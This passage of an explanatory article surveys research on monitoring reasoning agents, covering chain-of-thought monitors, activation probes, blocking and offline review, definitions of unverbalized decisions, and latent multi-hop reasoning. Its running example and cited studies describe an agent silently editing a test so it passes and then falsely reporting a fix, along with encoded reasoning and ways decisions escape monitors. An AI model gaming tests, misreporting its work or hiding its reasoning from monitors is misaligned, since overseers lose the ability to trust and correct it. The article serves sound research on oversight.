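# Monitoring decisions that reasoning models make without verbalizing them

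## How a reasoning agent chooses an action and what a monitor can read

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes working notes for itself, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. Developers can connect such a model to software tools so that it can run commands, edit files or browse the web. The model and its tools together are called an agent. No developer can yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, so many use monitors. These are programs, often language models themselves, that read part of what the agent produces and flag signs of misbehaviour. Many monitors read the chain of thought. They are weakest at catching unverbalized decisions, which are choices whose deciding computation or reason nobody can find in that text.

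### One step of an agent

Engineers call the software around the model a harness, and its core is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an output that makes software do something, such as run a command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of rounds. The full record of reasoning text, tool calls and tool results is called the agent's trajectory.

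Any reasoning text comes before the tool call. Codex treats it as a separate item and includes it in the next round's prompt, along with the call and its result. The loop doesn't require reasoning text, though, so a harness can execute a tool call without any before it.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The test checks that an invoice comes to 107.50, and the program computes 107.49. The agent's first tool call runs the test, and the harness appends the error message to the prompt. On the next round the model writes: "The rounding error could be in any of three modules. Quickest is to change the expected total in the test to 107.49." It then calls the file-editing tool to change the number in the test file, runs the test again and tells the user that the test passes, although the program still computes the wrong total.

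The model could also take the same step without the reasoning. It would receive the error message and immediately produce the call that alters the test file. The edit and the cheerful final report would be exactly the same, but the admission would be missing.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI recorded pairs much like this one in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They gave models a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, so any run that passed the tests must have involved a trick. In one run, the model considered replacing a piece of the running program and wrote in its chain of thought that this "is arguably cheating". In another, the model subverted the tests with no hint of it in its reasoning and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

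### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that each transform them. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. One part, attention, lets each position in the text draw on the activations at earlier positions, and the other processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token based on these probabilities.

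One such run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and begins the next pass. A tool call is a string of tokens, so even the silent edit takes many passes. But a single token, the first in the file's name, could determine whether the model repairs the program or alters the test.

Within a pass, each layer works on what earlier layers produced, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but does not raise that limit, because attention at layer 10 can only draw on what layer 9 and those below it have produced, at whatever position. A result that first appears at layer 40 can reach layer 41 at later positions, but not layer 5. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can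 get from late layers back to early ones only if the model writes a token and takes it in again as input.

This is why writing helps with work in which each step depends on the last. An agent that traces the wrong total backwards through the program must find which function produced it, then which function supplied that one, and so on. If it writes down the name of the first function, the next pass can start from that name and use every layer to look for the second. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens can perform up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 60 in a single pass. However, each token carries far less information than the activations that produced it.

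Complexity theory supports the intuition. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them within the class TC⁰, roughly the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length. With a long enough chain of thought, transformers can solve problems in classes that theorists believe are much larger, including every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the chain's length, they can simulate any computer program. The proofs use the written tokens to store the simulated machine's state after each step.

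Counting layers is still a crude measure of the limit, since one layer may contain a single multiplication or many operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary steps instead. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and take the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is the greatest such depth between two points that a person can read, which in an ordinary transformer are one token and the next. Their smallest worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its three rounds of arithmetic take 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a depth of 9.

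The same method gives much larger numbers for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These figures are upper limits, and a trained network may not use all the depth it has. The steps counted are additions and multiplications, and a single inference may need a great many of them.

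The ceiling also depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one token to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a further large increase if a model feeds its final activations back in as the next "thought" and nobody can read those activations. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly before producing any output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can carry out any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations and without written steps. Outsiders often cannot tell which design a company uses. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has proposed that companies let third parties verify reports of the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal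 prototypes.

### What each monitor receives

Developers came to rely on the chain of thought because, as Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025, long serial reasoning has to pass through it and people can understand it by default. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the chain of thought may contain an intention that training would penalize in the answer. Models that misbehaved often wrote lines such as "Let's hack". As of November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) still listed the chain of thought, along with actions and activations, among the things the company had relied on.

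Monitors differ first in the input they receive. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds that work on text, and a fourth kind works on the network itself. The table shows all four applied to the invoice example.

| Monitor | Material it receives, besides the inputs | Edit with an admission | Edit with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | Reasoning text | The plan, in plain words | Nothing |
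| Action-only | Tool calls, tool results and final message | A changed number in a test file | The same changed number |
| Full-context | Reasoning text and actions | The change and the reason for it | The change without a reason |
| Activation | Numbers from inside the network | A score for whatever property the builders chose | A score for the same property |

The action-only row matters because the edit, though visible in both versions, doesn't show why it was made. Programmers often change tests for good reasons. The expected total may have been wrong, or the tax rate may have changed. A monitor that receives only the edit has to work out from the surrounding code whether 107.50 was the right answer, which can be as hard as the original task. A monitor that can read the admission doesn't need to work this out. In tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the chain of thought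 clearly outperformed monitors that read only the actions, and monitors that read both did better still. The researchers say they generally use full-context monitors in practice.

An activation monitor does not need the model to have written anything. It is typically a probe, a small classifier that developers train to recognize a pattern in the activations, and its score is only as reliable as its training examples. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, which has activation probes at the lowest level, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and people.

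What a monitor can read also depends on who runs it. When Codex calls OpenAI's servers, they return a reasoning item containing a short summary and a block of encrypted text, as Bolin's code samples show. The server can decrypt that block on the next round, but the user's software cannot. OpenAI can therefore monitor the raw chain of thought, while a customer's monitor that relies on these responses can read only the summary of the reasoning. A summary of the invoice step might read "Updating the test for the invoice total", which is accurate but omits what a reviewer would want to know.

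### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can act before or after a tool call runs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes blocking, in which the monitor stops an action before it does harm, as a core approach. The older method is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic found that users who must approve every command stop paying close attention, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a replacement in which a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files, before the call runs.

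OpenAI's equivalent steps in only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox, a restricted area in which it may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A separate reviewing agent examined the other 720 and refused 7. The coding agent then found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The invoice edit would normally be among the 9,280, because the sandbox permits changes to files in the project folder. The reviewer would therefore not examine it, whether or not the agent admitted what it was doing.

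Later review is better suited to catching that kind of act. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how monitors at AI companies read transcripts of internal agents' work and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge. Such a monitor has the whole trajectory, so it can compare the agent's final report with what the agent did, but it cannot undo damage such as a deleted database. A blocking monitor has the advantage of receiving the reasoning before the call it explains, but loses that advantage when the call arrives without any reasoning.

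### Recall and false positives

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply recall by the share of innocent cases the monitor does not flag. On this measure, flagging everything scores 0 and guessing at random scores 0.25.

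When misbehaviour is rare, even a low false positive rate produces a lot of work. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 trajectories the agent altered a test to hide a fault, and that it admitted this in 40 of them. A CoT-only monitor that catches those 40 but misses the other 10 has a recall of 80%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 innocent trajectories, reviewers receive about 140 flags, of which about 100 are false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work or disruption each flag causes. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful if the response to a flag is to have the model try again.

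Calculating the 80% recall also requires knowing about all 50 cases. If the developers had looked for cases only by searching the reasoning text for admissions, they would have found 40, and the same monitor would appear to have a recall of 100%. Any test of monitoring against silent decisions therefore needs another way to establish what the agent did. Impossible tasks serve this purpose because, when their tests pass, the experimenters know that the model cheated, whatever it wrote beforehand.

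## What counts as a decision the model did not verbalize

An impossible task can show that an agent cheated, but not why its reasoning text contains no sign of cheating. Four processes could lead the agent in the invoice example to change the test without admitting it, and a monitor that works for one may fail for another.

### Four routes to the same edit

The simplest is a silent action, in which no reasoning text precedes the tool call.

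In a settled choice, the model writes text before the call, but the text doesn't affect the choice. The network has already arrived at the edit before the model writes a few sentences about the three modules and concludes that the expected total must be out of date. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model reaches its answer before the text or early in it, and works back from the conclusion. Tool calls can follow this pattern, according to Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, who could sometimes predict a call from the activations before the model had written any reasoning (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026).

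A factor is omitted when the reasoning text contributes to the decision but leaves out something that changed the action. Suppose the user mentions that a release will go out as soon as all tests pass. The agent works through the rounding rules, finds an argument for 107.49 and edits the test because of that argument. Its reasoning never mentions the release, but if the user hadn't brought it up, the agent would have repaired the program instead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) describes this as nudged reasoning. In the paper's experiments, an unmentioned hint biased many small steps, such as whether to backtrack, and the hint's effect usually grew gradually over the text.

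The last route is latent reasoning, in which the model does multi-step reasoning in its activations. A model that feeds its activations back into its early layers could compare both repairs at length and then write only the tool call or an ordinary remark about rounding. The routes can overlap, since latent reasoning may also produce a silent action or a settled choice.

Encoded reasoning differs in that the tokens contain the content, but an ordinary reader cannot understand it because the model uses a private shorthand or hides meaning in its word choice. Liu and colleagues test for this by having another model reword the text while keeping its meaning. If the rewording makes the original answer much less likely, the original wording carried information beyond its plain meaning.

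*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). A text in cipher can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. A silent action has no text to score, and latent reasoning leaves gaps in coverage. But a text that omits a factor can still pass on both, because the argument for 107.49 may be complete and readable without mentioning the release.

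### A counterfactual definition

A definition therefore has to refer to what changes the action, not only to what the argument needs. A factor f is unverbalized if adding or removing it changes the probability of the action, but a reader who understands ordinary language and has the task's inputs cannot tell from the text that f mattered. Suppose the agent alters the test in 70 of 100 runs when the request mentions the release, and in 40 of 100 when it does not. Mentioning the release then raises the probability of the edit by 30 percentage points. If reviewers cannot tell from the texts that the release mattered, it is an unverbalized factor.

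*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test uses two variants of each input, one promoting a concept and one diminishing it, and collects the pairs in which the model's yes-or-no decision differs. The concept counts as an influence if decisions flip in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain. It counts as unverbalized if the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs. In a synthetic loan task with 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

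Repeating a fact does not count as citing it as a reason. An agent that begins "The user wants the tests to pass before the release" has restated the request without giving a reason for the edit. Researchers disagree about whether a denial counts as verbalization. Arcuschin and colleagues count a remark that religion is "not a factor". *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) sorts texts into "none", "noticed" and "influenced", and classes a dismissal as "noticed". The stricter rule fits monitoring better, since an agent that calls the release irrelevant when it decided the choice has misled its reader.

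The result also depends on how broadly one describes f. *OwlSight* (2026) distinguishes fine-grained factors, such as one particular claim in the prompt, from coarse-grained ones, such as yielding to outside pressure. A reader might infer that the agent was in a hurry without being able to trace the hurry to the release, and that may be enough for a monitor that looks for corner-cutting.

We also shouldn't expect the release to show up in every text. In the invented figures above, 40 of the 70 edits would have happened anyway, so the sentence accounts for only about 43% of them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) allows for this by dividing the monitor's detection rate by the share of outcomes attributable to the factor and capping the score at 1. A monitor that detected the influence of the release in 30 of the 70 texts would score 1.

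### What each test can get wrong

Experimenters can detect a settled choice by deleting the text or cutting it short. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the text after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer no longer changes after the second sentence, the rest had no effect on it. Liu and colleagues compute a score from the probability of the answer with the text, p, and without it, q:

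(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If the invoice edit has a probability of 0.9 with the text and 0.1 without it, the score is 0.91. If the text makes no difference, the score is 0. A silent action has no text to delete, as the log already shows, but a second run with reasoning switched on can show whether writing before acting would have changed the action.

Deleting reasoning text can give misleading results. A model may settle a choice early and still explain it accurately, and Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc text is not automatically unfaithful. The model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea seem unimportant, so Macar and colleagues resample until the idea no longer reappears. They also found that handwritten insertions, which the model was unlikely to have written itself, had small and unstable effects.

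Measuring how much a model's answers change when its reasoning text is removed can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. When the researchers blocked access to the reasoning text, Qwen's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's, as if Qwen relied less on what it had written.

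The natural test for an omitted factor is to change it and run the agent again. Investigators must guess which factor to change, and the edit may alter something else. They also need many runs, because a model that picks tokens at random can reach different decisions from identical inputs. Interpreting the text is harder when it doesn't mention a factor that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a text may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any account in words compresses what the network did. With 16 samples per question, one small model had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata. Unmentioned hints could also influence the answer partly through the text. Their case supports the text more as an explanation than as a safeguard,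 because a monitor gets only the one text that the agent wrote before it acted.

Reading the activations is the test for latent reasoning and for choices that the network settles before it writes any text. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers in their activations before they write their reasoning. But an answer that can be read from the activations is not necessarily a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the option a model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. So a probe may pick up the next word rather than the eventual choice. The problem is not universal, since the final answer was easier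 to read than the upcoming option in another model, on a different task and with a different type of probe.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that an answer readable early on may not be the one the model would give at that point, and later computation may change it. Han and colleagues point out that a failed probe also proves little, because it may have failed due to how it was trained.

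### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reports what produced the output. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can infer a given property of the behaviour from what it receives. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures both. For faithfulness, a second model predicts how the first will answer an altered question, with and without seeing the first model's reasoning, and the score reflects how much seeing the reasoning improves accuracy. For monitorability, the researchers introduce an influence that changes the answer and check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the text alone. The faithfulness score is an indirect measure because, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet interpret a network's computation well enough to compare it with the text directly.

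Jia and colleagues require a faithful text to be sufficient, so that an outsider could infer the answer from it; complete, so that the prompt adds nothing relevant to the answer; and necessary, so that changing the text would change the answer. In the release example, the text is sufficient and necessary but not complete.

An incomplete text can still give a monitor everything it needs. For example, "Quickest is to change the expected total in the test to 107.49" doesn't mention the release but still exposes the tampering. For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) does not require full faithfulness. Its safety argument requires only that a model cannot reason its way to a dangerous act without the monitor catching it, so irrelevant or decorative reasoning does not weaken the argument.

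*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on what any monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning text and Y the property of interest, here whether the edit hides a fault. An ideal monitor gains at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)) in accuracy by reading Z as well as X, where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that Z gives about Y beyond what X gives. If this information is zero, a better monitor will not help. This can happen even when the agent cannot do the task without the reasoning text. For example, the agent may use the text to work out which line to edit, while nothing in the text shows whether the edit hides a fault.

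A monitor can also fail when it has all the relevant material. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it and the correct answer. The jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In a separate test, a monitor identified all 22 cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success provides no evidence about the reasoning text.

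### Reasoning as computation or as rationalization

How far a reader can trust a model's written reasoning depends partly on whether the model needed to write it. Schulz summarises a distinction that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues drew in July 2025 between CoT-as-computation, where the model has to write in order to reach the result, and CoT-as-rationalization, where it could have reached the result without writing and the text may be an afterthought. According to Schulz, models of the time reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text, but unreliably when they did not. Korbak and colleagues likewise distinguish the necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so, which further training could weaken.

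A single trajectory can contain both steps that the model has to write out and decisions that it can make without writing anything. The model may be unable to trace the wrong total back through a chain of functions without notes, but deciding to overwrite a number in a test takes very little serial computation. It can therefore write pages of necessary debugging before making a choice that the debugging did not influence. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that even when the text is part of the computation, it may leave out some of the information the model used. In the invoice example, the release could bias steps that the agent had to write down.

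### Ability, tendency and frequency

Experimenters measure a model's ability to act without writing out its reasoning by preventing it from writing any. Its tendency to do so is how often it acts this way in a given kind of situation when it is free to write. How often silent decisions happen in use also depends on how often such situations arise. Suppose a model can always make the invoice edit without writing out its reasoning, and does so in 5% of runs on impossible tasks. If one real request in 1,000 contains an impossible task, one request in 20,000 ends in a silent edit.

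A model that cannot do something dangerous without its reasoning text does not do it that way, so Schulz's safety argument starts by showing that inability. Showing that a model has an ability implies much less, because the model may not use it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this point about models that can control what their reasoning contains. Such a model would still have to use that ability without doing worse at its task, and it may not do so.

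A tendency measured in one setting also does not carry over to the next. Emmons and colleagues gave five 2025 models coverage scores of 95 to 99%, but only on hard benchmark questions that the models answered correctly, so the scores do not cover routine tool calls. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that all 15 open-weight models studied followed a cue without saying so more often when the cue arrived in a tool result.

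### Hard cases

An agent that starts work by listing the files in the project folder, without writing any text, has taken a silent action. The definition excludes this action because no hidden factor made a difference. The agent would do the same for almost any request, and a reader who has the request knows why. Counting every tool call without text would include the listing and overstate the number of hidden decisions. The listing would count if a line in an earlier tool result had led the agent to list a folder unrelated to the task.

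Suppose the agent writes that it will change the test's expected total if its first repair fails, spends three rounds on the repair, and then edits the test without comment. The decision counts as verbalized because the harness has kept the plan in the prompt and anyone who reads the whole trajectory can find it. A monitor that receives only the current round would still miss it. The old plan may also no longer be the real reason for the edit. Investigators can check by removing the plan from the prompt and rerunning the last round several times to see whether the agent still edits the test.

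Li and colleagues distinguish internal computation, raw reasoning text, processed versions such as summaries, and explanations for users, and note that information can get lost at each step. If the raw text contains the plan to change the test but the provider's summary does not, the model verbalized its decision and the provider withheld it. A customer's monitor that reads only the summary is no more useful than if the model had not written the plan down, and the customer cannot tell whether the model or the provider left it out.

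The definition is hardest to apply to a compressed note such as "3m no, T49 go". An ordinary reader cannot tell what mattered, so the factors behind the edit count as unverbalized for that reader. But the tokens may contain the whole decision, which would make this encoded reasoning. Schulz calls such private language linguistic drift and expects pressure to shorten the reasoning to encourage it. Anwar and colleagues' analysis suggests checking whether a second copy of the agent's model can use the note to predict the edit, since a monitor built on the same model has no difficulty interpreting the text. If the copy predicts the edit much better with the note than without it, the note contains the information and a translator might recover it. If the note makes no difference, it probably had little to do with the edit.

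## How models chain facts together without writing the steps

Researchers mostly study latent reasoning with trivia questions, because they know in advance which step the model has to take without writing it. One such prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model must complete with its next word. The answer depends on two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Looking up each fact is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The first fact is called the bridge fact, and Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is called the bridge entity.

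In the simplest account, early layers retrieve Texas at the position of the word "Dallas". Attention then carries that information to the end of the prompt. There, later layers combine it with the request for a capital and retrieve Austin, which the model writes without mentioning Texas.

A model that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas has not necessarily identified the state as Texas first. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so the model could go straight from one city to the other. To rule out this shortcut, researchers have to find a representation of Texas in the model's activations and show that changing it changes the answer.

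### Evidence that models use the bridge

Early results were mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, from the song to Stevie Wonder, they replaced another song title with "Superstition" and checked whether the activations shifted towards his name. This happened in about 70% of cases. To test the second hop, from Stevie Wonder to his mother, they pushed the activations further towards his name and checked whether the completion moved closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

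Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) addressed shortcuts in a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by dropping every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. For example, a model may be able to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born simply because her name often appears near "United States".

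In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and do the second lookup in later ones. They suggested that the second hop fails when the bridge emerges after the layers that could have used it have already run. To test this, they copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers, according to a summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Writing "Texas" down has a similar effect, because the model then processes the word again from the first layer.

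*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed picture of the Dallas prompt. The Anthropic team used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a more readable imitation of the model in which 30 million units, called features, replace the original neurons. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. By tracing which features strengthened which others, the team found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". The model also used a shortcut to Austin in parallel with this path.

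The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the Texas features stayed largely unchanged, but Claude produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the original answer had come only from the shortcut, replacing the Texas features would have made no difference. But this is one prompt, and the published cases are ones where the method worked. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

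*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, tested more prompts on newer models. It computed a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that word at some later point. The researchers used these directions to replace one unspoken word with another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such replacements made the intended new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have used a shortcut that skips the intermediate step, or a single word's direction may have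 captured that step badly.

Because the direction for spider might already have encoded part of the answer, 8, the team also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concept, here the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. The same removal hurt performance on maths word problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. That fits the idea that a model can keep an intermediate result either in the text it writes or in its activations.

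### Whether the hops follow the order of the layers

The bridge entity can matter even if models don't always resolve the facts in order from earlier to later layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, follow this order on questions with two, three and four hops. They kept the questions for which a model got both the whole question and every single fact right. They then copied activations from a chosen layer and position into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what those activations represent, and recorded the earliest layer at which the description included a bridge entity or the final answer.

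On four-hop questions, Llama3-8B's answer became readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6, on average. The answer appeared at the end of the prompt and the bridge at the position of the question's subject. If the model resolved the hops in order, the bridge should have become readable first. The model can't have derived that early answer from a bridge that appears only at a later layer, at least in the form this method detects.

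GPT-J's averages on four-hop questions kept the expected order. For Llama3-8B, Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions and found that the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge in 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions. They write that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages but not of these counts.

Their explanation is that the wording of a question activates many associated facts in the early layers, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. However, an answer that is readable in the early layers may have little effect on the output. In GPT-J, disturbing the early activations at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than disturbing those at the subject, but in Llama3-8B, the stronger model, it had a much smaller one. This calls for the same caution as probes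 that pick up an option the model is about to mention instead of its final choice.

The choice of questions may also explain part of the result. Among questions for which Llama3-8B could recall every fact, it answered 59% of those with two hops and 41% of those with either three or four. If the model worked through each hop in turn, we would expect a fourth hop to lower its accuracy. Some of the longer questions may have answers that the model can predict from the subject and the wording, without first finding the bridge.

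### How training affects the ability to combine facts

A model can know two facts and still be unable to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and an employer. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. A model with 774 million parameters did no better than one with 124 million.

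The researchers then added training texts that combined two facts for only some of the people. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for those in this group who were left out of the later question-and-answer training. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 to 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Three-hop accuracy was equally low for both groups.

Two-hop accuracy stayed at 2% when the added texts included both the friend's name and the friend's birthday, but rose to 54% when they left out the name. Practice with the intermediate step written out therefore did not teach these models to answer without writing it out.

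Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can reason silently about an individual only if its pretraining data showed that individual in combined contexts. An earlier paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), suggests a looser condition. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary training. It may therefore be enough for one of the two facts to be well connected to the rest of what the model knows. Both experiments use artificial facts, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts side by side, have the same effect as their added texts.

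### Two and three hops in frontier models

Most well-known facts appear in many contexts in frontier models' training data, so these models should be better at chaining them. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) measured this with unlikely combinations of real facts. For example, he asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86. Few documents would mention both facts together.

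Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. He also left out descriptions that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat them as a single item. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Most failures without written reasoning must therefore come from combining the facts, not from lacking them.

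Without any reasoning text, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's figures are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to start its answers for it and count any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini's scores.

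The familiarity of the facts also affected scores, but not consistently. On a subset of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score with extra tokens in the prompt rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 with lookup tables for every hop in the prompt, so that it could find each fact by matching text. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The network evidently has enough layers for four simple lookups in sequence, which suggests that a shortage of layers alone doesn't explain the four-hop failures. Recalling facts from memory seems to need more layers than matching text, or to be less reliable.

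These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may manage longer chains. Hop counts also don't measure how much real work a model could do without writing out the steps. For that, researchers use the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning.

### Filler tokens

The scores improve if the prompt contains more text, even text unrelated to the question. This kind of text is called filler, and filler tokens can be as meaningless as a row of dots. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

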